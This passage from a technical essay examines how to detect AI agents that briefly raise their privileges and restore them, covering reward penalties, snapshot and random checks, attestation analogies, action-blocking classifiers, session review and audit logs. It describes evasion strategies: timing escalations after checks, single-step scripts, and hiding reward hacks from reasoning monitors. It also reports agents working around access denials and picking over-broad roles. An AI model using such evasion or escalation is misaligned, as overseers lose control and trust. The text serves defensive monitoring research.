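Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a language model with a measure close to the ones above. The agent works at a command line and through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. Before each action runs, a separate program estimates how much authority the action would use. Afterwards, the program makes a second estimate from changed files, process records and the services' logs, and keeps the higher of the two. The measure could therefore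 still include the authority used by a script that raises and restores access within one step, if the program detects either the command or its effects.

The program scores authority from 0 to 1 in six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting changes. For each dimension, it takes the peak over the episode, $\mathbf{z}_\tau$, and subtracts the amount that the designers judged sufficient for the task, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{req}}$:

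$$\Delta = \max(\mathbf{z}_\tau - \mathbf{z}_{\text{req}},\, \mathbf{0}).$$

The subtraction lets an agent use extra authority without penalty when the task needs it, although what the task needs can differ from what the agent is permitted to do. After privilege peaks, later use up to that level adds no further penalty for the peak, so it helps that the penalty also includes a capped amount for excess at individual steps. Blocked attempts count too. Tu and Tu note that their penalty isn't potential-based, so it can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and they chose it for that reason.

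After training on 1,500 tasks, Qwen3.5-4B was tested on 500 others. "Safe success", which means completing the task correctly without excess authority, rose from 64.4% to 98.5% of episodes. Most of that 34.1-point gain came from completing more tasks, since successful episodes with excess authority fell by only 3.8 points, from 132 to 23 out of 2,896. Among successful episodes alone, however, the share with excess authority fell sharply, from 6.6% to 0.8%.

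Those figures come from the best of three training runs, and Tu and Tu selected that run using some of the same test tasks. On those tasks, it reached 97.6% safe success and the other two reached about 86%, compared with 61.7% before training. The improvement barely carried over to ToolPrivBench, where narrow tools fail and the agent can move to broader ones. The rate of over-privileged choices there was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. It fell to 38.1% only after training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on such situations.

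The study also does not isolate the effect of the privilege penalty. Tu and Tu set the weights by hand and did not test large changes to them. Completing a task earns 0.60, and the privilege penalty $P$ has a weight of 0.20. If $P$ were 1 and no other penalty applied, the agent in the earlier example would still gain from escalating, because raising the success rate by 40 points would add 0.24, more than the 0.20 penalty. Separate penalties for blocked actions and forbidden reads make this less likely, but they don't cover every escalation.

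Yang and colleagues, who built ToolPrivBench, tried a simpler reward that ranks whole trajectories. Success with narrow tools scores best, escalating after a real attempt with them is acceptable, and going straight to a broad tool gets the heaviest penalty. They trained the models first on worked examples, then with this reward. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed. The smaller Qwen3-4B's rate fell to 39.7%.

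Yang and colleagues also tested a general safety training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense if models learn to recognise harmful requests, because a request to check a calendar doesn't look harmful.

### Costs of measuring

The program has to record permissions at every step, and recording only the agent's own account may not be enough. If the agent creates a second administrator account and works through that, its original account stays at level 1 and the total over time is zero. The same happens if it starts a subagent with looser permissions. A useful record has to cover every account and process that the agent controls.

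Someone also has to decide how much each privilege counts. The five levels used here treat each step up as equally serious, which is why A and D both total 24. If administrator access counted as 20 instead of 4, A would total 120 and D would remain at 24. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem of leaving out such weights with a hypothetical AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system has a reason to produce a small amount of toxic waste rather than a larger amount of harmless waste. An unweighted privilege measure could likewise make an agent prefer one look at the payroll to ten looks at a staff directory. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, though people would then have to judge a great many permissions.

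Penalties can also suppress the agent's assigned work. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gave an early demonstration in a simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent had to create or remove patterns, or find an exit, without disturbing the rest of the board. Wainwright and Eckersley penalized it for every cell that differed from its starting state and removed the penalty if it restored the cell. Temporary changes therefore added no net penalty over an episode, but the agent was still penalized for any change that remained at the end, including changes the task required.

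In the task of finding the exit, even small penalties were ruinous:

| Penalty per changed cell | Levels completed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

The agent had no memory and found this task hard even without the penalty, so the collapse may overstate the problem. But the penalty did not make the agent safer. In another task, the agent had to remove patterns while other cells kept growing at random. A penalty of 0.5 increased the disruption to the random growth from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to return the board to its starting state. The penalty worked better in the removal task without random growth, where a value of 1.0 reduced side effects from 0.27 to 0.19 and lowered performance from 0.76 to 0.70.

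Finding a suitable penalty is hard because the useful range may be narrow. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent never reached the goal when the penalty weight exceeded 1. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who starts with a high penalty and lowers it in fixed steps might go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

Suppose the agent in episode C needs the administrator access that its user has approved, and succeeds 90% of the time. The combined penalty of 0.15 per level raised and 0.01 per level for each step comes to 0.84, so the agent's average reward is 0.06. If it succeeded only 80% of the time, its average reward would be −0.04, and it would do better by not attempting the task. Subtracting the authorised levels removes the penalty, but any error in the record of what the user authorised brings some of it back.

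## Checking the state at intervals during the episode

The simplest way to monitor an agent's privileges during an episode is to take snapshots between the start and the end. Each snapshot lists the permissions in force at that step, and a program compares them with the agent's normal permissions. A snapshot detects an escalation only if the agent has the extra privilege at that moment. The chance of detection depends on how many steps the agent keeps the extra privilege and whether it can predict the check.

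Suppose a program checks the state every 20 steps. It catches episode A only because the agent happens to become an administrator at step 40. If the agent had waited one step, it would have held level 5 in steps 41 to 46 and restored level 1 before the check at step 60. An agent that knows the schedule can always do this if it needs fewer than 20 steps. An agent that doesn't know the schedule may still learn the timing. If thousands of training episodes use the same schedule, attempts that escalate just after a check receive more reward than attempts that escalate just before one, so training reinforces escalating just after a check.

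### Random checks

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends including random checks so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. In the simplest version, the program checks each step with probability $p$, independently of every other step. If the agent holds extra privilege for $h$ steps, the chance that at least one check catches it is

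$$d = 1 - (1-p)^h.$$

With $p = 1/20$, an episode of 100 steps has five checks on average, as many as under the fixed schedule.

| Episode | Steps above level 1 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.265 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 6 | 0.265 |
| D | 24 | 0.71 |
| E | None recorded | 0 |

Only the total number of steps with raised privileges matters, so the agent in D gains nothing by splitting its 24 steps into twelve short periods. C again looks the same as A. Catching A 95% of the time would require checking about 39% of steps, and catching B that often would require checking 95% of them.

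Another option is to choose a random starting point and then check every 20 steps. This catches A slightly more often, 30% of the time. But an agent that notices one check can infer that the next 19 steps won't be checked. If the checks were independent, it couldn't use one to predict the next.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that models adapt to predictable checks. In one condition, the training program audited an answer whenever two automatic scores for it differed by more than a threshold. Answers then clustered just below the threshold, with an excess of 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The estimate is imprecise (its interval runs from 0.1% to 7.5%), and these audits examined answers, not permissions.

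### How large a penalty has to be

Checks can deter escalation without catching every case. In the earlier example, escalating raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 90%. If the agent loses $F$ whenever a check catches it, and restoring its settings costs nothing, escalation stops paying when

$$0.9 - dF < 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > \frac{0.4}{d}.$$

To deter the agent, the penalty must exceed about 1.5 in A, 8 in B and 0.56 in D. No penalty would deter it in E. Simply failing every episode in which a check finds extra privilege would deter the agent in D but not in A, because in A it would still succeed undetected $0.9 \times 0.735 = 66\%$ of the time.

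*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies. They comply with a rule only if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by what they would lose if caught. The paper also allows for inspectors who miss violations. If each snapshot detected extra privilege only 80% of the time, perhaps because it left out some accounts, the chance of catching A would fall to 22% and the necessary penalty would rise to about 1.8.

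A penalty that deters one holding time may not deter a slightly shorter one. With a penalty of 1.6, an agent that holds level 5 for six steps earns 0.48 on average, less than it would earn by working honestly. It earns 0.54 if it finishes in five steps and 0.82 if it finishes in one. If it uses a script that does everything between two snapshots, it earns the full 0.9. These checks therefore favour faster escalation, as a time penalty does.

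Raising the penalty to 8 or more seems like an easy answer, but it may not work with the group-based training described earlier, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation that divides the rewards. In a group of eight, no attempt's advantage can fall below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, whatever the penalty. Suppose one attempt escalates and the other seven work honestly. If no check catches the escalation, its average advantage is about +0.74. Even with an enormous penalty, training discourages escalation only if

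$$2.65\,d > 0.74\,(1-d),$$

which requires $d$ to be above about 0.22. A passes this threshold, but B is far below it. A developer using this method would have to check more often to deter B.

Frequent, mild audits also worked better than rare, harsh ones in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. The researchers kept the average fine constant and compared, for example, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 with a 20% chance of a fine of 5. Each tenfold increase in audit probability raised the model's win rate in a judge's comparisons by a modest 3.9 percentage points.

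Large penalties can also make inspectors less careful. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" from inspection theory. If an inspector finds checks burdensome and can choose how often to make them, a larger penalty leads to fewer checks, and violations end up as common as before. A program that always checks one step in 20 avoids this, as long as nobody lowers the rate to save money.

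### Malware that leaves before the check

Computer security researchers have studied a closely related problem in small devices such as sensors and electricity meters. In remote attestation, a trusted computer sends a device a fresh number. The device computes a fingerprint from its memory, that number, and a secret key, and the trusted computer compares the result with the expected one. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes how malware could defeat this check in a city's energy sensors. The malware replaces the software, reports false readings, and restores the original software just before the scheduled check. If it can detect the request arriving, it can remove itself then, even when the schedule is unpredictable.

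In *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017), a device measures itself on a schedule, without waiting for a request. Each record contains the time, a hash of the memory, and a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. A trusted computer collects the records later. Malware can delete records but can't forge them, and a missing record is suspicious.

The design assumes that only the measuring program can read the key, that nothing can interrupt a measurement, and that software can't change the clock. It can also use irregular intervals, which the device generates from the key and hides from other software. The extra hardware increases the size of a simple processor by 13–14%, no more than ordinary attestation requires. Measuring 10 MB of memory takes 0.29 seconds on a 1 GHz device, but measuring 10 KB takes about 7 seconds on an 8 MHz one.

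SMARM, introduced in *Remote attestation of IoT devices via SMARM* (2018), addresses malware that moves around while a measurement is in progress. It divides memory into $n$ blocks and measures them in a secret random order, letting other programs run between blocks. Malware that jumps to a new block after each measurement has a $1/n$ chance of being in the next one measured, so it escapes with probability

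$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

Seven full measurements reduce the malware's chance of escaping detection to below one in a thousand, assuming that it fits in one block and can't learn the order in which the blocks are measured.

Smaller blocks shorten interruptions but require more work and more protected storage. On a test board with 256 MB of memory, shuffling lengthened a measurement by 41% with 2,048 blocks and by 0.8% with 32. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) confirmed this trade-off in *SMARM+* on devices with time-critical tasks, where large blocks disrupted the tasks and small ones needed too much protected storage. Their variants need less storage but take more time and energy.

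SMARM doesn't catch malware that leaves before the measurement starts. *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) credits self-measurement with catching this malware as well as the kind SMARM catches, but to catch malware that leaves, self-measurement must take a measurement while the malware is there.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate how often a device would have to measure its memory to catch malware that can arrive and leave between measurements. If the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and leave, each gap between measurements must be shorter than that. Measuring 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, so the device would spend almost 80% of its time on measurement. Random intervals don't avoid this, because the longest possible gap must still be under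 a million cycles.

### Recording the change instead

The RATA system detects changes made between checks without measuring more often. A small hardware circuit records the time of the latest write to program memory, and software can read that time but not alter it. The next attestation includes the time, and the trusted computer compares it with that of the last authorised update. A second version, for devices without a reliable clock, stores the number from the first authenticated request after a change, so the trusted computer can detect that the memory changed between two checks.

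Malware can't avoid this by erasing itself, since that is also a write. RATA adds less than 5% to the processor's hardware and no running time. It can make checks faster, because a device whose memory hasn't changed only has to attest the stored time. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), this takes about 50 milliseconds on a device with 8 KB of program memory, compared with 1 second for a full measurement.

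The same idea applies to permissions. Raising a setting and restoring it are both changes, so a record of every permission change would contain two entries for A, two for B and 24 for D, however briefly the raised permissions lasted. Even a script that raises and restores access within one step would leave two entries, provided that the agent couldn't alter the record.

RATA stores only the time of the latest change, though, which would not be enough for an agent. One stored time suits a device whose software rarely changes, but a user may approve several changes to an agent's permissions during an episode. A later approved change would overwrite the time of an earlier unapproved one. A developer would need at least a count of the changes, and preferably a full list, which many cloud services already keep.

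### Where agents differ from infected devices

Attestation depends on knowing what the memory should contain, but an agent's job is to change its surroundings, so most of the state has no fixed reference. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem in apps that manage mobile networks, whose memory and settings may change legitimately, especially if the apps use machine learning. *PDRIMA* (2025), a system for protected areas of a processor, re-measures only the parts of a program that should stay the same. An agent's permission settings are a reasonable counterpart to those parts, but they can also change with approval, as in C.

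RATA also relies on one circuit monitoring every write, and on malware having to enter program memory before it can run. An agent's permissions may be spread over an operating system, several databases and outside services, and no single component monitors them all. Episode E goes undetected for this reason. A record of permission changes also has no entry for the misuse of a privilege the agent already has, or for the reading of a secret, as in B.

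Agents are easier to monitor than malware on a small processor, where comparable checks would take too many resources. Agents usually run in virtual machines, simulated computers that the host machine can pause and inspect from outside. Running the checking program on the host protects it from an agent that has become an administrator inside the virtual machine. Agents also act in separate steps, so a program can check permissions after each one, as the trajectory measures already require. Only E and escalations within a single step would then go undetected.

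### The cost of taking snapshots

Full snapshots of an agent's environment slow down an episode, because the agent has to wait for each one. *DeltaBox* (2026) timed two systems that save the whole state of a virtual machine, and a snapshot took 0.84 seconds in one and 1.07 seconds in the other. At the faster speed, a snapshot at every step adds 84 seconds to a 100-step episode, while one every 20 steps adds about 4 seconds. Over a training run of 80,000 episodes, snapshots at every step would take about 78 machine-days, and snapshots every 20 steps would take about four. Copying the machine's memory took 84% of the snapshot time in the faster system. A program that only lists permissions doesn't need that copy, so it can avoid most of the delay.

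Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the run's 8 million steps would take 256 MB, whereas storing a 1 GB memory image for each would take 8 petabytes. But a hash shows only that something changed, and a reviewer who wants to know which permission changed needs the permission list itself. ERASMUS limits storage by overwriting its oldest records, which is safe only if somebody collects them first.

Snapshots can also disrupt the agent's work. Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues give the example of a fire alarm that can't respond for about 7 seconds while it measures 1 GB of memory. Pausing an agent to take a snapshot could similarly make its connection to another service time out. An agent that compares clock times might also notice the pause and infer that a check has just happened.

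If the agent keeps running during a check, it could move extra privilege from an account the program hasn't read yet to one it has already read, which is the problem SMARM addresses. Letting the agent postpone a check is also risky. *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2018) considers letting urgent tasks interrupt a measurement, but malware could then interrupt every one. As a compromise, the paper proposes limiting how many measurements in a row can be missing.

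There is no agreed way to choose the interval between checks. *ESAU* (2026), which describes an attestation scheme for large networks of devices, found no practical standard in earlier work. Keylime, a widely cited attestation tool, checks every 2 seconds by default, but ESAU set the interval at 30 minutes to an hour because its networks couldn't complete the process in 2 seconds. For agents, a better guide would be how long the raised privileges are held in the shortest escalation worth catching. When an agent steals a single secret, it holds them for one step or less.

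## Reviewing each action as it happens

An agent may hold a raised privilege for only one step, but it still has to issue a command to get it. A monitor that reviews commands can therefore catch escalations too brief for snapshot checks. Its verdict on the action at step $t$ depends only on that action and what came before it:

$$v_t = g(s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The formula includes nothing after step $t$, so the agent can't change the verdict by restoring its settings later. If the monitor blocks the action before it runs, the settings don't change in the first place.

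Claude Code's auto mode is a monitor of this kind. It twice stopped Mythos Preview from starting a process with elevated permissions. Anthropic has published the feature's design and test results.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Auto mode makes most of these decisions for them. It sorts actions into three tiers:

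1. Built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, run without review. So do commands that the user has chosen to always allow, although auto mode suspends any such rule that is broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review.
3. A language model, called the classifier, reviews everything else before it runs. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere and the starting of subagents.

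Edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control such as Git. This assumes that the project uses version control, that somebody reads the changes, and that an edit does no harm before then. Version control also misses any edit that the agent reverses before the next commit, just as a final-state check would miss it. The classifier can still catch some harmful edits, because an edited program usually does nothing until the agent runs a command to start it. The classifier is instructed to judge both that command and what the script would do.

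The classifier works in two stages. It first answers "allow" or "block", under instructions to err towards blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs immediately. If it answers "block", the classifier rereads the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is seldom needed.

In both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive justification for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the explanations and results did worse on a set of real overeager actions. A classifier that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked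 actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding the results makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

The classifier then applies more than twenty default rules about what to block. One group covers actions that weaken security, including switching off logs and changing the agent's own permission settings. The classifier next checks for exceptions, then considers what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches (parallel versions of the project) from a shared server.

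After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program brings in the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Subagents need an extra check because they receive their instructions from the main agent, and a classifier that saw only the subagent's session would mistake those instructions for a user's request. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's real request. It also reviews the subagent's history when the work comes back, but can then only attach a warning.

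### What the tests found

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The tool calls came from Anthropic's employees. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. A rate of 17% is about nine misses out of 52, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so the classifier may do worse on actions that people tend to overlook.

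In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of changes to a project), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite part of the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, so the problem remains unsolved.

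The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August and updated in October. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers had approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked. They refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

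The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

These testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an ordinary user, so 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own files. The classifier missed 17% of the commands in March and 11% in August, but this doesn't show that it improved, because the August commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the March cases depended on a subtle question of consent. The August post gives no new false-alarm rate, so the 0.4% from March is still the latest figure.

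Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of this gap may come from differences in their work. Apollo Research also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

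One incident inside Anthropic closely resembles the start of a transient escalation. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked the command because the role didn't match the request. Nobody can know whether Claude would have given up the role afterwards, but a monitor that reviews each action as it happens can block the escalation either way.

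### Why most alarms are false

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if bad actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and the March rates apply. Out of a million actions, 100 are bad and 999,900 are harmless:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true alarms} &= 100 \times 0.83 = 83 \\
\text{false alarms} &= 999{,}900 \times 0.004 \approx 4{,}000
\end{aligned}$$

Only about 2% of the alarms are true, and 17 bad actions go undetected. If bad actions were a hundred times more common, the same classifier would produce alarms that are true about 68% of the time.

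In this example, the quick filter alone would catch about 93 of the bad actions but raise about 85,000 false alarms. Adding the slower stage removes about 81,000 of those false alarms but also dismisses ten of the bad actions the filter caught.

Whether 4,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another route, so a false alarm adds one retry. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing all 4,083 would take 340 hours, or about four hours for each bad action caught. The reviewer would also see about 48 false alarms for every true one, and might become as careless as the users who approve nearly every request.

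A count of blocked actions is therefore poor evidence that a monitor is working. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a block since mid-May, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions already has a 10% chance of at least one block:

$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 0.10.$$

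The Gusto figure could consist mostly of real catches or almost entirely of false alarms.

### Reviewing whole sessions afterwards

OpenAI built a different kind of monitor for its staff's coding agents, one that reviews each session after it ends. Tarre (2026) described it in March in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at that time. It receives the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool call results. Within 30 minutes, it assigns the session a category and a severity level, and it sends suspicious sessions to people.

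In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, as well as some they hadn't reported. Catching the reported cases is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use.

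In one flagged session, an agent met an "Access is denied" error, tried several ways around the restriction, and eventually switched to an approach that complied with it. Its final work would have looked fine to a reviewer who saw only that. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the attempts. Rewriting the instructions made such incidents less common but didn't end them.

According to Tarre, less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage in March. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports an October estimate for agents inside OpenAI that run on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the monitoring system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of these agents' activity. The two figures cover different models and different kinds of traffic, so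 they don't contradict each other, but METR's is the better guide to the coverage of OpenAI's stronger agents.

The two designs differ in when they act, what they know and what they cost:

| | Blocking each action | Reviewing the session later |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for a verdict before acting | The verdict comes after the action, often after the session |
| Context | Only what has happened so far | The whole session, including any restoration |
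| Cost of reviewing | One verdict for every action that needs review | One verdict per session |
| Cost of a false alarm | An interruption to the agent's work | A reviewer's time |

Delay matters most for actions that nobody can undo. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. Both responses were quick, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

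A later review has more context than a blocking monitor, which has to decide on a request for administrator access before the agent has used that access. A reviewer with the record of the whole session can see the agent raise its access, read two tables and restore the setting. The reviewer can also use the restoration as evidence, even though it hides the change from a check of the final state.

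Blocking is also more expensive. If every step adds the same amount of text to the record, a monitor that rereads the record at each of 100 steps reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$$

steps' worth of text, about 50 times as much as a single review at the end. In practice the gap is smaller, because the system can store and reuse much of its earlier computation. Auto mode saves more by leaving out tool results and by letting many actions skip the classifier.

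A developer can use both designs, as Anthropic does. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on later review and on classifiers that block actions inside the company. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic writes that it has extended later review to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, which still leaves gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

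METR reviewed the part of the August report on misaligned models. In its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities rather than the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

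### When a verdict becomes part of the reward

A developer might use a monitor's verdicts in training by deducting points from every attempt it flags. The advantage formula would then reinforce the attempts that the monitor doesn't flag, both the honest ones and those containing misbehaviour that it missed.

Google ran into this problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

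- hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%
- features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%
- the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Hacking had probably increased, but a developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459 for every 1,000 hacks at the start.

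The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. thezvi also discusses a case in which Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning to grading pressure.

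OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning, so using its verdicts as a penalty would risk the same result. Auto mode's classifier never receives the reasoning, so a penalty based on its verdicts would give the agent no direct incentive to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. The penalty could still teach the agent to choose actions that the classifier misses.

Blocking changes the incentive in another way. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds 50% of the time honestly and 90% of the time if it escalates. Suppose a monitor catches 83% of escalations, and ignore the small cost of restoring the settings. If the monitor only imposes a penalty $F$ afterwards, escalation stops paying when

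$$0.9 - 0.83F < 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > 0.48.$$

If the monitor blocks the escalation, the agent has to fall back on honest work. Without any penalty, its average reward is then

$$0.83 \times 0.5 + 0.17 \times 0.9 = 0.568.$$

This is still slightly better than never trying, so blocking alone would not stop training from reinforcing the attempts. A penalty of just over 0.08 for each blocked attempt, about a sixth of the penalty that later review requires, would remove the advantage.

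Both results assume that the monitor keeps catching 83%. If training moved the agent towards escalations that the monitor caught only 40% of the time, the penalty for a blocked attempt would have to exceed 0.6. A developer would need to keep measuring the miss rate on new cases kept out of training. The task may also be getting more difficult, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

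### The five episodes under an action monitor

Suppose a classifier like auto mode's misses 17% of unauthorised actions. In episode A, it has three chances to raise an alarm: when the agent makes itself an administrator and at each of the two protected operations. If its errors were independent, it would miss all three only 0.5% of the time. However, most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from a mistake about consent. If the classifier wrongly treats administrator access as approved by the user, it will probably allow whatever the agent does with that access, so it could miss the whole episode close to 17% of the time.

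In Episode B, there may be only one chance to protect the secret. Auto mode doesn't review calls to its built-in file-reading tools, so it can stop the agent from reading the secret with one of them only by blocking the earlier command that raises the agent's access. A later review could only show the owner that the agent had read the secret, which is still useful if the secret is a password the owner can change.

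In D, the classifier reviews twelve small privilege rises and twelve protected operations. Three blocks in a row would bring in the user. The classifier could treat one approved rise as consent to the other eleven, or let each rise through because it seems too minor to block. A review of the whole session suits this episode better because the total makes it serious.

C is the first episode that this method can treat differently from A for a reason other than luck. The commands in A and C are identical, but the classifier also receives the user's messages, which in C may contain the approval. If the user gave the approval somewhere else, such as in an email or a company's ticketing system, the classifier will probably block the agent and the user will have to approve the access again.

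The monitor can also catch E, which every measure and snapshot missed. The environment doesn't record the agent's role in the outside service, but the agent has to send a command to change that role, and auto mode reviews calls to outside services before they run. The blocked request for an administrator role instead of read-only billing access was such a command.

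## Audit logs

A monitor that reviews actions as they happen will miss some escalations. An audit log gives people a second chance to find them, because the system writes each entry when the event happens and restoring a setting only adds another entry.

### What the log has to contain

These invented entries would be enough to reveal episode A, in which the agent briefly becomes an administrator and reads two off-limits tables:

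| No. | Time (UTC) | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 | 09:14:02 | report-agent, episode 52 | Gave report-agent the administrator role |
| 812 | 09:14:09 | report-agent, episode 52 | Read the payroll table |
| 813 | 09:14:15 | report-agent, episode 52 | Read the contracts table |
| 814 | 09:14:21 | report-agent, episode 52 | Removed the administrator role from report-agent |

A reader needs entry 811 to understand how the agent managed the two odd reads in entries 812 and 813, and needs those two entries to know what it did with its 19 seconds of extra access. Entry 814 shows when the access ended and why the final state looks normal.

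The "who acted" column is hard to fill in. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare coding agents with operating systems and point out that an agent has no identity of its own, because it acts with the full authority of the person who started it. A log on a programmer's laptop might therefore attribute all four entries to the programmer. In Codex CLI, one of the products they tested, a subagent could also put a false sender's name on its report, and the result looked the same as a real label. The program that runs the agent should therefore add the label for each agent and episode.

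An audit log should take its times from a clock that the agent can't set. When a tool returned a false time, the agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted it in all 15 runs. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock.

### Pairing a grant with its withdrawal

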